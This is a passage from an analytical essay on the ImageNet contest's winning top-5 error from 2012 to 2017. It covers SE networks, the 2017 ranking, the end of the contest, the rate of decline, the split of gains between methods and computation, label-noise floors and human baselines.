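The error fell in every case, by 7 to 13 percent of its previous value. With SE blocks, the 50-layer ResNet came within 0.1 points of the ordinary 101-layer network's error while using about half the computation.

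The gain on the 50-layer ResNet, 0.86 percentage points, depends partly on how the team trained the networks. In a second set of experiments, the team made about 300 passes through the training images instead of 100, reduced the size of the weight adjustments only when validation results stopped improving, and used label smoothing, which discourages a network from becoming too certain of any one label. With this better training, the ordinary network's error was 6.55 percent and the SE version's was 6.03, so the gain fell to 0.52 points.

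These longer experiments also controlled for the extra weights. The team removed the averaging step but kept the same number of weights, so the multipliers at each position depended only on the channels at that position. The error was then 6.39 percent, which means extra weights and local rescaling account for 0.16 of the 0.52 points, and information from the whole picture accounts for the other 0.36.

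To see what the blocks had learned, the team compared the blocks' multipliers for photographs of goldfish, pugs, planes and cliffs. In the early layers the multipliers were nearly the same for all four categories. Deeper in the network they differed between categories, but in one of the last blocks most were close to 1, which left those channels nearly unchanged. Consistent with this, taking the blocks out of the final stage raised the top-5 error by less than 0.1 points and removed more than half of the added weights.

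The strongest single network in the paper, SENet-154, is a modified 152-layer ResNeXt with SE blocks. Its validation error with one crop was 4.47 percent at the usual 224 pixels and 3.79 percent at 320 pixels. Training it on 320-pixel crops as well lowered this to 3.58 percent, about the same as Microsoft's winning ensemble of 2015. SENet-154 also had a redesigned first layer, dropout and label smoothing. The team did not report results for a version without SE blocks, so it is unknown how much the blocks contributed.

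WMW achieved its official score of 2.251 percent by averaging the predictions of a small group of SENets over many crops and image sizes. Hu, Shen and Sun write in their slides for the contest workshop, also titled *Squeeze-and-Excitation Networks*, that they trained on rotated and recoloured images and used a sampling method that balanced the categories. The winning error fell by 25 percent in 2017, while SE blocks reduced the error of single networks by at most 13 percent. If the effect on an ensemble was similar, SE blocks explain at most about half of the year's fall, and the rest came from stronger base networks, training and averaging.

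### The 2017 ranking

ImageNet (2017) announced the final results on 17 July 2017, less than ten months after those of 2016. The four best teams that trained their models on the provided data all had a lower error than the 2016 winner.

| Team | Top-5 error (%) | Fewer photographs missed than the 2016 winner |
|---|---|---|
| WMW | 2.251 | 740 |
| Trimps-Soushen | 2.481 | 510 |
| NUS-Qihoo_DPNs | 2.740 | 251 |
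| BDAT | 2.962 | 29 |

WMW's lead of 230 photographs over Trimps-Soushen is too large to be due to chance, even if the two systems had no mistakes in common. The same is true of the top three teams' improvements on the 2016 score, but BDAT's improvement of 29 photographs could easily be due to chance. Without WMW, the winning error would still have fallen by 17 percent. Only 4 of the 11 teams beat the previous winner, compared with 10 of 14 the year before.

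Trimps-Soushen worked mainly on overfitting in 2017. It used stochastic depth, altered the training images and removed layers it considered redundant. NUS-Qihoo_DPNs, from the National University of Singapore and the company Qihoo 360, introduced Dual Path Networks. These combine a residual path, which adds each correction to the existing channels, with a second path that keeps the existing channels and appends new ones. The best Dual Path Network had a validation error of 4.16 percent with one 320-pixel crop. For the contest, the team averaged four of its own networks with several existing designs, including ResNeXt and DenseNet, according to workshop slides by Chen, Li and colleagues.

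At the bottom of the list, one team's only entry had an error of 99.63 percent, slightly worse than random guessing. Three entries from another team did no better, although its other two had errors below 5 percent. A mistake in numbering the categories would produce scores like these.

Two 2017 entries support comparing results between 2016 and 2017. BDAT, which included researchers from NUIST, a Nanjing university that had competed in 2016, submitted one entry marked "former". That entry's classification error of 3.461 percent and localisation error of 9.0593 percent exactly match those of one of NUIST's 2016 entries. An entry from FACEALL-BUPT also had exactly the same classification score as the team had the year before. Identical scores on 100,000 photographs are strong evidence that the test had not changed, and ImageNet's 2017 rules also state that it had not.

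In 2017, WMW won only the classification ranking. The rules awarded the combined task to the team with the lowest localisation error, so teams had to submit bounding boxes as well as labels. WMW submitted no boxes, and NUS-Qihoo_DPNs won with a localisation error of 6.23 percent. In 2016, Trimps-Soushen had come first in both rankings.

### Why the contest ended

The organisers announced the end of the contest in advance, on the page for "Beyond ILSVRC", a workshop on 26 July 2017. The workshop would "mark the last of the ImageNet Challenge competitions" and focus on unanswered questions (ImageNet, 2017). The organisers planned to compare the results with the computer vision systems that companies were using, which they described as one of the contest's original goals. They also asked the invited speakers to discuss future problems, "from cognitive vision, to robot vision, and beyond".

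On the day of the workshop, ImageNet posted that it was "passing the baton to Kaggle", a website that hosts machine learning competitions. All three tasks of 2017 would continue there: locating objects in images from the 1,000 categories, detecting every object that belongs to one of 200 categories, and detecting objects in video. The yearly contest ended, but the organisers intended researchers to keep using its tests.

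The organisers gave no explicit reason for stopping in either announcement. They may have considered image classification solved, which would fit their interest in new problems, but they ended the detection contests at the same time, and those had more room for improvement. According to Park and colleagues, the best score for detecting objects in still images rose from 66 out of 100 in 2016 to 73 in 2017.

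## Was the descent smooth?

The winning error fell in every contest, but not at an even pace. Russakovsky and colleagues report "a steady reduction of error every year" in the contests up to 2014, which is true only of the direction. How uneven the pace looks depends on the scale of measurement and on the time between contests, which ranged from nine to sixteen months.

### Three scales

The table shows each year's progress in three ways. The last two columns use the reciprocal of the error, which is the number of photographs a system labelled for each one it missed. AI Impacts used this scale in its calculation for 2012.

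| Contest | Top-5 error (%) | Fall in points | Proportional drop (%) | Photographs per mistake | Rise in photographs per mistake |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 | 28.2 | | | 3.5 | |
| 2011 | 25.8 | 2.4 | 9 | 3.9 | 0.3 |
| 2012 | 16.42 | 9.4 | 36 | 6.1 | 2.2 |
| 2013 | 11.74 | 4.7 | 28 | 8.5 | 2.4 |
| 2014 | 6.66 | 5.1 | 43 | 15.0 | 6.5 |
| 2015 | 3.57 | 3.1 | 46 | 28.0 | 13.0 |
| 2016 | 2.99 | 0.6 | 16 | 33.4 | 5.4 |
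| 2017 | 2.25 | 0.7 | 25 | 44.4 | 11.0 |

Which year had the largest improvement depends on the measure. In percentage points, the error fell by far the most in 2012 and barely fell after 2015. Proportionally, it fell the most in 2015, and the 2012 drop was only the third largest. In the average number of photographs classified per mistake, the largest gain was again in 2015 and the second largest in 2017, while the 2012 gain was smaller than every later one.

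Percentage points are a poor scale for judging whether the pace was steady, because once the error was 6.66 percent, no system could repeat the 9.4-point fall of 2012. A proportional drop, such as removing a third of the remaining mistakes, is possible at any error rate. The proportional scale is not perfectly neutral, since the remaining mistakes may be harder to remove than the earlier ones, but it is the natural scale for testing whether the rate was constant.

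### One rate for all six contests

If the error falls by the same share $r$ every year, then after $t$ years

$$E_t = E_0\,(1-r)^t, \qquad \text{halving time} = \frac{\ln 2}{-\ln(1-r)}$$

Between 2012 and 2017 the winning error fell from 16.42 to 2.25 percent. The average decline was $r = 1 - (2.25/16.42)^{1/5} = 0.33$, or 33 percent a year, which halves the error every 1.7 years. This calculation uses only the first and last scores, but a straight line fitted to the logarithms of all six gives 34 percent a year and nearly the same halving time.

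| Contest | Actual error (%) | Error on the fitted line (%) | Difference from the line (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2012 | 16.42 | 15.96 | +3 |
| 2013 | 11.74 | 10.50 | +12 |
| 2014 | 6.66 | 6.90 | −4 |
| 2015 | 3.57 | 4.54 | −21 |
| 2016 | 2.99 | 2.99 | 0 |
| 2017 | 2.25 | 1.96 | +15 |

The line accounts for 97 percent of the variation in the logarithms, but the error fell more than sevenfold, and almost any series that falls that far without rising will lie close to a straight line. How the scores depart from the line is more informative. They start slightly above it, fall well below it in 2015 and end above it, as they would if a fast decline gave way to a slower one. The error fell by 40 percent a year from 2012 to 2015, halving every 16 months, and by 21 percent a year from 2015 to 2017, a rate that would halve it in three years.

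### Correcting for the contest dates

These rates assume that the contests were exactly a year apart. Submission deadlines are the best dates to use instead, since they mark the end of each team's work. The deadlines were 30 September 2012 (ImageNet), 15 November 2013 (ImageNet, 2013), 15 August 2014 (ImageNet, 2014), 13 November 2015 (ImageNet, 2015), 9 September 2016 and 30 June 2017.

For two contests $d$ days apart, the yearly rate is

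$$r = 1 - \left(\frac{E_{\text{later}}}{E_{\text{earlier}}}\right)^{365.25/d}$$

The winning error fell to 0.567 of its 2013 value in the 273 days between the 2013 and 2014 deadlines. That is equivalent to a fall of 53 percent a year (0.567^(365.25/273) = 0.468). At that rate the error would halve in 11 months.

| Contests | Months between deadlines | Proportional drop (%) | Yearly rate, by deadlines (%) | Yearly rate, by results dates (%) |
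|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2012 to 2013 | 13.5 | 28 | 26 | 27 |
| 2013 to 2014 | 9.0 | 43 | 53 | 53 |
| 2014 to 2015 | 14.9 | 46 | 39 | 38 |
| 2015 to 2016 | 9.9 | 16 | 19 | 20 |
| 2016 to 2017 | 9.7 | 25 | 30 | 30 |

The fastest stretch is now the one that ended with GoogLeNet in 2014, because the 2015 teams had almost six months longer. On this measure, the error fell slightly faster in the last stretch, at 30 percent a year, than in the first stretch after AlexNet, at 26 percent.

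Using the dates of the results instead of the deadlines changes no rate by more than about two points. The only conflict in the record is on the 2013 page, which dates the results to 14 November, a day before the deadline and eight days before the last date for updating entries, so at least one of its dates must be wrong. Moving that year's deadline by a week changes the two rates that depend on it by at most a point.

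Unevenly spaced deadlines can make a smooth decline look uneven. If the error had fallen at a constant 34 percent a year, the average rate between the first and last deadlines, the contests from 2013 to 2017 would have recorded drops of 38, 27, 41, 29 and 29 percent. The actual drops were 28, 43, 46, 16 and 25 percent. The spacing helps explain why the 2015 drop looks so large, but it makes the contrast between 2013 and 2014 harder to explain, since the larger drop came in the shorter interval.

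When the line is refitted with the real dates, the error falls by 36 percent a year and halves every 19 months. The scatter around the line, measured by the sum of squared differences, shrinks by about a quarter. The slowdown is also smaller, with the error falling by 39 percent a year up to 2015 and 25 percent afterwards, compared with 40 and 21 percent when every gap counts as a year.

### Sampling noise does not explain the bends

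Russakovsky and colleagues' 99.9 percent intervals for 2012 to 2014, and intervals calculated from the scores for 2015 to 2017, show how much the choice of test photographs could have affected each year's error. The largest plausible drop between two years is from the top of the first year's interval to the bottom of the second's, and the smallest is from the bottom of the first to the top of the second.

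- 2013: 25 to 32 percent
- 2014: 39 to 47 percent
- 2015: 41 to 51 percent
- 2016: 6 to 25 percent
- 2017: 15 to 34 percent

The ranges for 2013 and 2014 do not overlap, so the speedup between those years was real. The slowdown from 2015 to 2016 was also real, since those ranges do not overlap either. The fitted line predicts about 4,540 missed photographs for 2015, but the winner missed 3,567. The random choice of photographs would rarely account for more than about 200 of that difference.

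It is less certain whether 2014 or 2015 had the larger proportional drop. The two differ by only 1.9 standard errors, just short of the usual threshold for significance. The proportional drop was larger in 2017 than in 2016 by 2.4 standard errors, so that recovery is probably real. Both calculations probably overstate the noise, because they ignore that the test photographs were the same each year.

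Luck in who entered and what they finished by the deadline matters more than luck in which photographs were in the test set. The runner-up's error was about 10 percent higher than the winner's in 2013, 2014 and 2017, so the point on the curve would have risen by that much if the winner had missed the deadline in one of those years. The departures from the line in 2013 and 2017, at 12 and 15 percent, are only slightly larger. The 2015 score depended less on this kind of luck, because two teams reached it independently.

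### Six points cannot settle the shape

The scores are precise, but there are only six of them, and the pace of research may vary from year to year for no systematic reason. One way to test for a real slowdown is to fit a line that can bend in 2015 and calculate how often ordinary scatter around a straight line would produce a bend at least as large. This happens about 6 percent of the time if the years are treated as evenly spaced, and about 18 percent of the time with the real dates.

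Even these figures overstate the evidence for a bend, because 2015 was chosen as the turning point after looking at the data. At the usual 5 percent significance level, the six scores are consistent with a single underlying rate and irregular progress around it. This is only weak evidence for a single rate, since a test with so few points would miss all but a very sharp bend.

Other shapes would also fit, including a curve that levels off towards an error floor. A 2018 contest would have helped to tell the shapes apart. Extending the straight line to that year gives an error of 1.3 percent, and extending the bent line gives 1.7 percent. On 100,000 photographs, that is a difference of about 400 mistakes, which is easily large enough to measure, though a single unusually good or bad entry could also have produced it.

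### What happened between contests

Google's February 2015 result of 4.82 percent, scored on the same test photographs, falls within the longest gap between contest results. The error fell from 6.66 to 4.82 percent in about six months, a rate of roughly 46 percent a year, and then to 3.57 percent in about nine months, a rate of roughly 34 percent a year. Including Google's result, the annual rates of decline after 2013 are 53, 46, 34, 19 and 30 percent, so the decline was already slowing before the 2015 contest. The abrupt change in 2015 seems partly due to the lack of an official score between August 2014 and November 2015.

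Contests can also make gradual progress look sudden, because months of work by many groups appear on one day. The evidence is against this explanation for Toronto's drop to 16 percent in 2012, since the best earlier published result and the best rival entry were both still at about 26 percent.

### The winner's curve and the field's

Eight different teams won the eight contests. When one team ran out of ideas, another could overtake it, so the winning error might be expected to fall more smoothly than any single team's. The University of Amsterdam's errors fit this well. They fell from 31.0 percent in 2011 to 29.6, 14.3 and 12.1 percent over the next three contests, drops of 5, 52 and 15 percent. The winning error fell by 36, 28 and 43 percent in the same contests.

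Tatsuya Harada's group at the University of Tokyo is a counterexample. Its errors from 2010 to 2014 were 44.6, 36.0, 26.2, 24.4 and 18.3 percent, with relative drops of 19, 27, 7 and 25 percent. The winning error's drops varied more over that period, from 9 to 43 percent. The Tokyo group never made a sudden large improvement, and it finished far behind. Taking the best score each year hides the stalls of individual teams, but it also selects whichever team has just made a breakthrough.

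Comparing the same place in the ranking from year to year reveals more. The table uses each team's best entry on provided data.

| Contest | Winner's proportional drop (%) | Second place (%) | Fourth place (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2013 | 28 | 51 | 50 |
| 2014 | 43 | 43 | 40 |
| 2015 | 46 | 51 | 40 |
| 2016 | 16 | 15 | 35 |
| 2017 | 25 | 18 | 7 |

The teams that finished behind the winner improved most in 2013, when they adopted convolutional networks. The second-place error fell by 4.8 points in 2012, from 31.0 to 26.2 percent, and then by 13.2 points in 2013, which was more than the winning error had fallen in 2012.

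The slowdown also came later for the typical strong team than for the winner, in 2017 rather than 2016. The fourth-place error fell by 35 percent in 2016, twice as much as the winner's, and then by only 7 percent in 2017, probably because other teams were still catching up with the 2015 results in 2016. The fourth-place error was 37 percent higher than the winner's in 2015 and only 6 percent higher a year later. The number of competing teams then fell from 14 to 11, which may have made fourth place easier to reach in 2017.

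### Mixed data tracks and changed rules

Some published curves start from AlexNet's 15.3 percent, the score with outside data. germank (2018), a GitHub user whose script plots each year's leading scores from 2011 to 2016, uses that figure for 2012 and Clarifai's 11.2 for 2013, then provided-data scores from 2014. Mixing the tracks distorts individual steps, especially 2012, but hardly affects the overall shape. The first three drops become 41, 27 and 41 percent instead of 36, 28 and 43. The error still falls furthest in points in 2012 and by the largest share in 2015, and 2013 to 2014 is still the fastest stretch once the dates are corrected. The average rate to 2017 is 32 percent a year instead of 33.

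The same script has a flaw that matters more for studying the field. It is meant to include one score per team, but its 2013 list includes two scores, 13.75 and 13.99 percent, that don't match any team's best result in Russakovsky and colleagues' table. The 13.99 percent score is from an earlier version of the Singapore team's entry.

The definition of provided data also changed. In 2014 it covered only the images for each task, but from 2015, according to ImageNet, teams could use images from any of the year's tasks. One of the new tasks came with 8.1 million training photographs of scenes, so a team could train on about seven times as many images and still count as using provided data. This probably made little difference to the scores. In 2016 the Nanjing team NUIST included a network trained partly on scene photographs, and ImageNet listed the entry under additional data anyway. The entry's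 best error was 3.88 percent, worse than the 3.35 percent of NUIST's best entry without that network.

The 2015 rules also dropped the separate classification task, so the later winning errors come from the classification column of the localisation results. Teams that cared only about labels could submit the whole photograph as the box. The change may have discouraged some of them, but the ResNeXt and WMW teams still entered.

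### One jump, steady decline, slower decline?

The curve is often summarised as a jump in 2012, then a steady decline, then a slower one. The jump is the best supported of the three, but the word is slightly misleading because it implies that progress then returned to its earlier rate. The error fell by 8 percent between the 2010 and 2011 results, and by at least 19 percent a year between contests after 2012. The earlier rate rests on a single interval in which the categories also changed, so its exact value means little. But the gap is wide enough to suggest that 2012 brought a lasting change of pace as well as a large single fall.

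"Steady" is the weakest part of the description. Between 2012 and 2015, the yearly rate of decline went from 26 to 53 to 39 percent, and sampling noise cannot explain the difference between the first two. The average of 39 percent is useful for describing how far the error fell, but the rate was not close to that average in either interval before the 2014 contest.

The winning scores did improve more slowly for a time, but it is doubtful that this was a lasting trend. The 2016 drop in error was smaller than in any earlier contest since 2011, and the difference is too large to be explained by chance in the choice of photographs. The rate of decline then rose to 30 percent, higher than the rate from 2012 to 2013. Two intervals are too few to show which of the last two rates was the exception.

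## What drove the fall, and why it slowed after 2015

Better methods probably account for about two thirds of the improvement on ImageNet between AlexNet and the networks of 2015 and 2016, and more computation for the other third. The decline in the winning error slowed after 2015, from 39 to 25 percent a year, and this is harder to explain. Wrong and ambiguous labels could account for most of the change in the average rate, but they could not explain why the error fell less in 2016 than in 2017.

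### The computation needed to match AlexNet

Hernandez and Brown (2020), in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, held accuracy fixed and measured how much computation later designs needed to reach it. They trained AlexNet and a series of later networks, mostly from public code, and recorded how many passes through the training images each one needed to match AlexNet. The target was a top-5 error of 20.9 percent. This is higher than AlexNet's published 18.2 percent for one network, partly because the published figure averages ten patches of each photograph. The computation is a product of three numbers:

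$$\text{computation} = \text{operations per image} \times \text{images per pass} \times \text{passes}$$

Every design trained on the same 1.28 million images, so the computation needed differed only in the operations per image and the number of passes through the images. AlexNet needed 0.77 billion operations per image and 90 passes. EfficientNet-b0, a small network from 2019, needed 0.39 billion and 4 passes. AlexNet therefore needed about (0.77 × 90) / (0.39 × 4) = 44 times as much computation, which means the amount needed had halved about every 16 months. Over the same seven years, Moore's law (the trend in computer chips) would have made computation about 11 times cheaper.

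| Design | Operations per image (billions) | Passes needed | Computation relative to AlexNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 0.77 | 90 | 1 |
| VGG, 11 layers | 7.98 | 12 | 1.4 |
| GoogLeNet | 2.00 | 8 | 0.23 |
| ResNet, 50 layers | 3.86 | 8 | 0.45 |
| ResNeXt, 50 layers | 4.29 | 7 | 0.43 |
| EfficientNet-b0 | 0.39 | 4 | 0.02 |

The later contest designs used more computation per image but needed far fewer passes through the training data. ResNet needed about twice as much computation as GoogLeNet to reach AlexNet's accuracy, although its final error was much lower. The computation needed to match AlexNet therefore shows how efficiently later designs could reproduce an old result, but it doesn't explain why the winning error fell.

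The factor of 44 also depends on details of the training. AlexNet had almost reached its final accuracy after 62 passes, and stopping it there would give a factor of 30. For the later networks, changing how quickly the weight adjustments shrank during training often altered the measured efficiency by a factor of two to four. Hernandez and Brown still think 44 is too low, mainly because their method does not count AlexNet's own advance to an accuracy that no earlier system had reached. They also made a rougher comparison at the accuracy of a 50-layer ResNet, where the computation needed halved every 17 months.

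### Dividing the gains between methods and computation

Erdil and Besiroglu (2022), in *Algorithmic progress in computer vision*, fitted a statistical model to the published results of more than a hundred networks. The model predicts top-1 accuracy $P$ from the year, the training computation and the number of training images:

$$P = \sigma(C) \times \sigma(D)$$

$$C = 0.889 + 0.159\,t + 0.154 \ln(\text{computation}), \qquad D = 1.783 + 0.019\,t + 0.063 \ln(\text{images})$$

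Here $t$ is the number of years since 2012, $\sigma$ is the sigmoid function, and computation and images are measured as multiples of AlexNet's. The terms in $t$ stand for better methods.

Suppose a network from 2016 used ten times AlexNet's computation and the same images. The model predicts 60.7 percent accuracy for AlexNet and 75.1 percent for the new network. Adding the four years of better methods first gains 10.4 points, and the extra computation then adds 4.0. Adding the computation first gains 5.8 points, and the methods then add 8.6. Since the order is arbitrary, Erdil and Besiroglu average each factor's gain over all possible orders. These averages are called Shapley values. In this example, methods account for 9.5 of the 14.4 points, or 66 percent, and computation accounts for the other 34 percent.

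Their results for real networks are similar during the contest years and quite different afterwards.

| From | To | Better methods (%) | More computation (%) | More images (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | ResNet, 50 layers | 65 | 35 | none |
| AlexNet | ResNeXt, 101 layers | 71 | 29 | none |
| ResNeXt, 101 layers | ViT-e, a much larger later network | 30 | 42 | 28 |

*Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) summarizes the study as showing that algorithms and hardware contributed about equally. That is a fair average over all the comparisons, but it understates how much methods mattered in the contest itself, where the training images hardly changed.

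The model can't explain the slowdown, because it assumes that methods improve at a constant rate. Erdil and Besiroglu warn against reading their result as evidence that the rate was constant. They estimate that better methods halved the computation needed every nine months, but the 95 percent interval runs from 4 to 25 months, which includes Hernandez and Brown's estimate of 16 months.

Erdil and Besiroglu attribute part of the difference between their nine months and the earlier study's 16 to that study's use of AlexNet's accuracy as the target, since their model implies faster progress at higher targets. But their table gives 7.7 months for a target of 60 percent top-1 accuracy, close to AlexNet's level. Most of the gap must therefore come from other differences between the methods.

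Later work challenges the idea that a better method saves the same share of computation at every scale. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), a study of language models, reports that large training runs gained far more from new methods than small ones did, so the measured rate of progress depends on the baseline. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) calls the model that assumes a constant saving "misspecified" for the same reason. On ImageNet, likewise, ResNet's shortcut connections helped at 34 layers but hardly at 18. Deeper networks need more computation, so the choice to credit such a gain to the method or to the computation is partly arbitrary.

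### An error floor from bad labels

If some labels are wrong or ambiguous, even a perfect recogniser would be marked wrong on some photographs. This would set a minimum error rate, and teams could reduce only the part of the error above it. As the total gets closer to that minimum, cutting the part above it by the same proportion lowers the total by a smaller proportion.

The organisers' figures suggest a floor of about 1 percent for the error. In a sample of 1,500 test photographs, Russakovsky and colleagues found five wrong labels, along with 24 mistakes by GoogLeNet on photographs that showed several objects and gave little sign of which one the label named. Together these are 29 photographs, or 1.9 percent. But the trained annotator made only 12 mistakes on such photographs, since a person can sometimes tell which object is the main subject. Using the annotator's count gives 17 photographs,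 or 1.1 percent.

The table subtracts an assumed floor of 1 percent from the last four winning errors and recalculates the drops.

| Contest | Winning error (%) | Error above the floor (%) | Drop in winning error (%) | Drop in error above the floor (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2014 | 6.66 | 5.66 | | |
| 2015 | 3.57 | 2.57 | 46 | 55 |
| 2016 | 2.99 | 1.99 | 16 | 23 |
| 2017 | 2.25 | 1.25 | 25 | 37 |

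Assuming a floor of 1 percent, and taking the contest dates into account, the error above the floor fell by 44 percent a year up to 2015 and by 36 percent a year afterwards. Subtracting this floor removes nearly half of the slowdown. Subtracting a floor of about 1.5 percent would remove all of it, because the remaining error would then fall by 47 percent a year in both periods.

Even so, a fixed floor can't fully explain the pattern, because it would make each drop smaller than the last, and the 2017 drop was larger than the 2016 one. Something else must have slowed progress in 2016 or sped it up in 2017.

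### What later audits found

Later researchers found far more bad labels than the organisers had. Volkov, Kisel and colleagues relabelled all 50,000 validation photographs for the newest full audit, *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever* (2026). Seven trained annotators worked through groups of related categories, with suggestions from several AI models, and drew a box around each object that a viewer would notice at once. They judged about 12 percent of the original labels to be wrong. A third of the photographs showed objects from more than one category, and 3.8 percent showed nothing from the 1,000 categories.

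Some of these verdicts are debatable. The annotators were not wildlife experts, and the suggestions may have influenced them. Kisel, Volkov and colleagues compared earlier audits in *Flaws of ImageNet, Computer Vision's Favorite Dataset* (2024). They found that 57 percent of the validation photographs had appeared in more than one audit, but that all the audits gave the same labels for only 33 percent of the full set. In *Hard or Mislabeled?* (2026), Guo puts the share of wrong labels at 11.1 percent using the labels of Volkov and colleagues, and at 15.7 percent using ReaL, an audit from 2020. For 86 percent of photographs, the two sets of labels agree on whether the original label was right.

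Many of the disputes come from the categories. ImageNet has separate categories for laptops and notebook computers, and for "sunglasses" and "sunglass". Its "tiger cat" category contains many photographs of tigers, which have their own category. *From ImageNet to Image Classification* (2020) reports that annotators often accepted several labels for a photograph, sometimes as many as ten, even when they saw only one object in it.

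The validation and test photographs came from the same collection, so about 12 percent of the test labels are probably wrong too. The 2017 winner still had a top-5 error of only 2.25 percent, partly because a network can include both "laptop" and "notebook" in its five guesses.

Networks also learn the dataset's mistakes, because the training images contain some of the same ones. Volkov and colleagues excluded the photographs with no valid category and rejected the original label on 4,150 of the remaining 48,114. The first guess of EVA-02, the most accurate network they tested, matched the original label on about 43,940 of the 48,114. On the photographs whose original label was right, EVA-02 gave a correct answer about 42,570 times, so it must have repeated a wrong label at least 1,370 times, or on a third of the 4,150. With five guesses, the share would probably be higher.

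This also helps to explain why the organisers found only five wrong labels in 1,500. They seem to have found these while inspecting the mistakes of GoogLeNet and the annotator. If both had included the wrong label among their five guesses, the organisers would have had no reason to look at the photograph. Their 0.3 percent is a poor estimate of how many labels are wrong, but a more useful estimate of how often a wrong label causes a system's answer to be marked as an error. It is still imprecise, since five in 1,500 is consistent with a true rate anywhere from 0.1 to 0.8 percent.

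Guo gives another way to estimate the floor. He tested 66 networks trained on ImageNet's labels and found 1,892 validation photographs that all of them got wrong on their first guess. Among those with a clear verdict, 61 percent had a wrong label, which comes to a little over 2 percent of the whole validation set. The networks would get some of these right with five guesses, so their top-5 floor is probably lower. According to Guo, *When does dough become a bagel?* (2022) found that roughly half of the best models' remaining mistakes were not genuine mistakes. This applies to first guesses, but if it also held for the 2017 winner's top-5 errors, the floor would be about 1.1 percent.

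In early 2016, Szegedy and colleagues concluded that their ensemble, with a test error of 3.08 percent, had not reached the label noise. The 2017 winner confirmed this with an error 27 percent lower. If label noise sets a floor of between 1 and 1.5 percent, roughly half to two thirds of the 2017 winner's mistakes were unavoidable.

### Smaller gains from depth and averaging

Adding layers had almost stopped helping by 2016. Microsoft's gains from extra depth were very small by 152 layers, and CU-DeepLink's networks of more than 500 layers did no better in the 2016 contest than ResNeXt did with 101. Making networks wider did not help much either. Szegedy and colleagues tested bigger and wider versions of their residual Inception networks and found they "performed very similarly".

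The fixed training set may be one reason the fall slowed after 2015. CU-DeepLink's networks overfitted, and Erdil and Besiroglu attribute about a quarter of the improvement after ResNeXt to larger training sets. But outside images hardly helped the Singapore team that tried them in 2017. More images may help only if the network is also much larger.

Averaging is a weaker explanation. It lowers the winning error every year, but it makes that error fall faster only if it removes a larger share of it than it did the year before.

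| Year | System | One network (%) | Several networks (%) | Share removed by averaging (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2012 | AlexNet | 18.2 (validation) | 16.4 (test) | 10 |
| 2013 | Clarifai | 12.54 (test) | 11.74 (test) | 6 |
| 2014 | GoogLeNet | 7.89 (validation) | 6.67 (validation) | 15 |
| 2015 | MSRA | 4.49 (validation) | 3.57 (test) | 20 |
| 2016 | SamExynos | 3.61 (test) | 3.17 (test) | 12 |

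Averaging several networks removed 6 percent of the error in 2013 and 20 percent in 2015. If it had removed only 6 percent in 2015, Microsoft would have scored about 4.2 percent instead of 3.57. In 2016, averaging removed a smaller share for Samsung's SamExynos team, which had the best single network. If it had still removed 20 percent, Samsung would have scored about 2.9 percent, and the winning error would have fallen by 19 percent that year instead of 16. The comparison is rough because the teams averaged different numbers of networks, but it suggests that averaging explains only a small part of the slowdown.

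Szegedy and colleagues were surprised that their improvements to single networks did not carry over fully to an ensemble. The shortfall was in top-1 error, which fell by 1.2 points for single networks and 0.8 for ensembles of four. Top-5 error, the contest's measure, fell by about half a point for both.

### Whether teams were trying less hard

Changes in the total number of entries don't match the timing of the slowdown. According to Park and colleagues, the total peaked at 172 in 2016, when the winning error fell least, and dropped to 115 in 2017, when the error fell faster again.

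However, these totals cover every task in the contest, and the classification field shrank earlier. The number of classification teams using only the provided data fell from 23 to 14 in 2016, which makes reduced effort a more plausible explanation for that year. But most of the missing teams would probably have finished well behind the leaders, and the winning error fell by more in 2017, when even fewer teams entered.

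Google's result from early 2016 is more interesting because the contest's own server scored it on the test photographs. It cut the lowest known error from 3.57 to 3.08 percent, which is 84 percent of the improvement that the 2016 contest recorded. The best entry that September missed only about 90 fewer photographs than Google's ensemble, so after a fast start to the year, progress nearly stopped for about seven months.

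Researchers may have moved on to other problems during those months, but we can't tell from the scores. AI as a whole was not short of money. Hernandez and Brown cite figures showing that private investment in AI startups rose from $7 billion in 2012 to $40 billion in 2018, and note that the computation used in the largest training runs grew about 300,000-fold over the same period. Some of this effort went into games and language rather than into improving ImageNet scores.

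### After the contest

The official top-5 scores end at 2.25 percent in 2017. Researchers kept using ImageNet, but the most widely reported figure became top-1 accuracy on the validation set, according to Volkov and colleagues. The AI Index (2021), Stanford University's yearly survey of the field, described performance as "starting to flatten" on some of the largest vision benchmarks.

Top-1 error nevertheless fell a long way after 2016. Google's 2016 ensemble had a top-1 error of 16.5 percent on the validation set. In the 2026 audit, EVA-02, a single network also trained on images from outside the challenge, had an error of 8.7 percent against the original labels. The audit left out the 1,886 photographs that show none of the categories. Even if EVA-02 had missed all of them, its error on the full set would have been 12.1 percent.

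A top-1 error gives only an upper limit on the top-5 error, so the later top-1 results do not show how far below 2.25 percent the top-5 error could fall. But they show that many of the wrong first guesses of 2016 were avoidable, so bad labels had not stopped progress on ImageNet.

Some of the later progress may consist of predicting the labels better without recognising the objects better. When Volkov and colleagues rescored the models with their corrected labels, which accept any object in the picture, EVA-02's accuracy rose by only 0.05 points, while that of GPT-5.4, a general-purpose model from OpenAI, rose by 5.1 points. EVA-02 had been trained on ImageNet's own labels and repeated many of their mistakes, so it lost about as many points from the corrections as it gained.

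## How many years the crossing of the human range took

The winning error took between two and just over three years to fall from an untrained person's level to a trained person's. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in ImageNet* (2020) estimates three years, from 2012 to 2015. The length depends on whose scores mark the two ends of the range, and very few people have taken the test.

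### What people scored on the same task

The best-known human score belongs to Andrej Karpathy, who worked in the Stanford group that ran the contest. In *What I learned from competing against a ConvNet on ImageNet*, Karpathy (2014) describes building a web page where users saw one photograph beside a list of all 1,000 categories, each with 13 example pictures, and picked five categories. Even labmates who knew the contest well found the task extremely hard. He then used GoogLeNet's predictions to cut the list to about 100 categories, but people still overlooked the right one, and their error rates reached 13 to 15 percent.

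Karpathy therefore practised on 500 validation photographs and labelled 1,500 test photographs himself. At his pace of about one a minute, the 2,000 photographs would have taken roughly 33 hours. He is annotator A1 in the organisers' paper, with an error of 5.1 percent. A second annotator, A2, practised on 100 photographs, labelled 258 and had an error of 12.0 percent.

To estimate the lower end of the range, AI Impacts had five people, some of its researchers and a few friends, try the public version of Karpathy's page. Their errors ran from 11 to 26 percent, with a median of 19. They had no time limit, so each person's score depended partly on patience. The public page also has a button that reveals the answer, so they may have learned some categories as they went.

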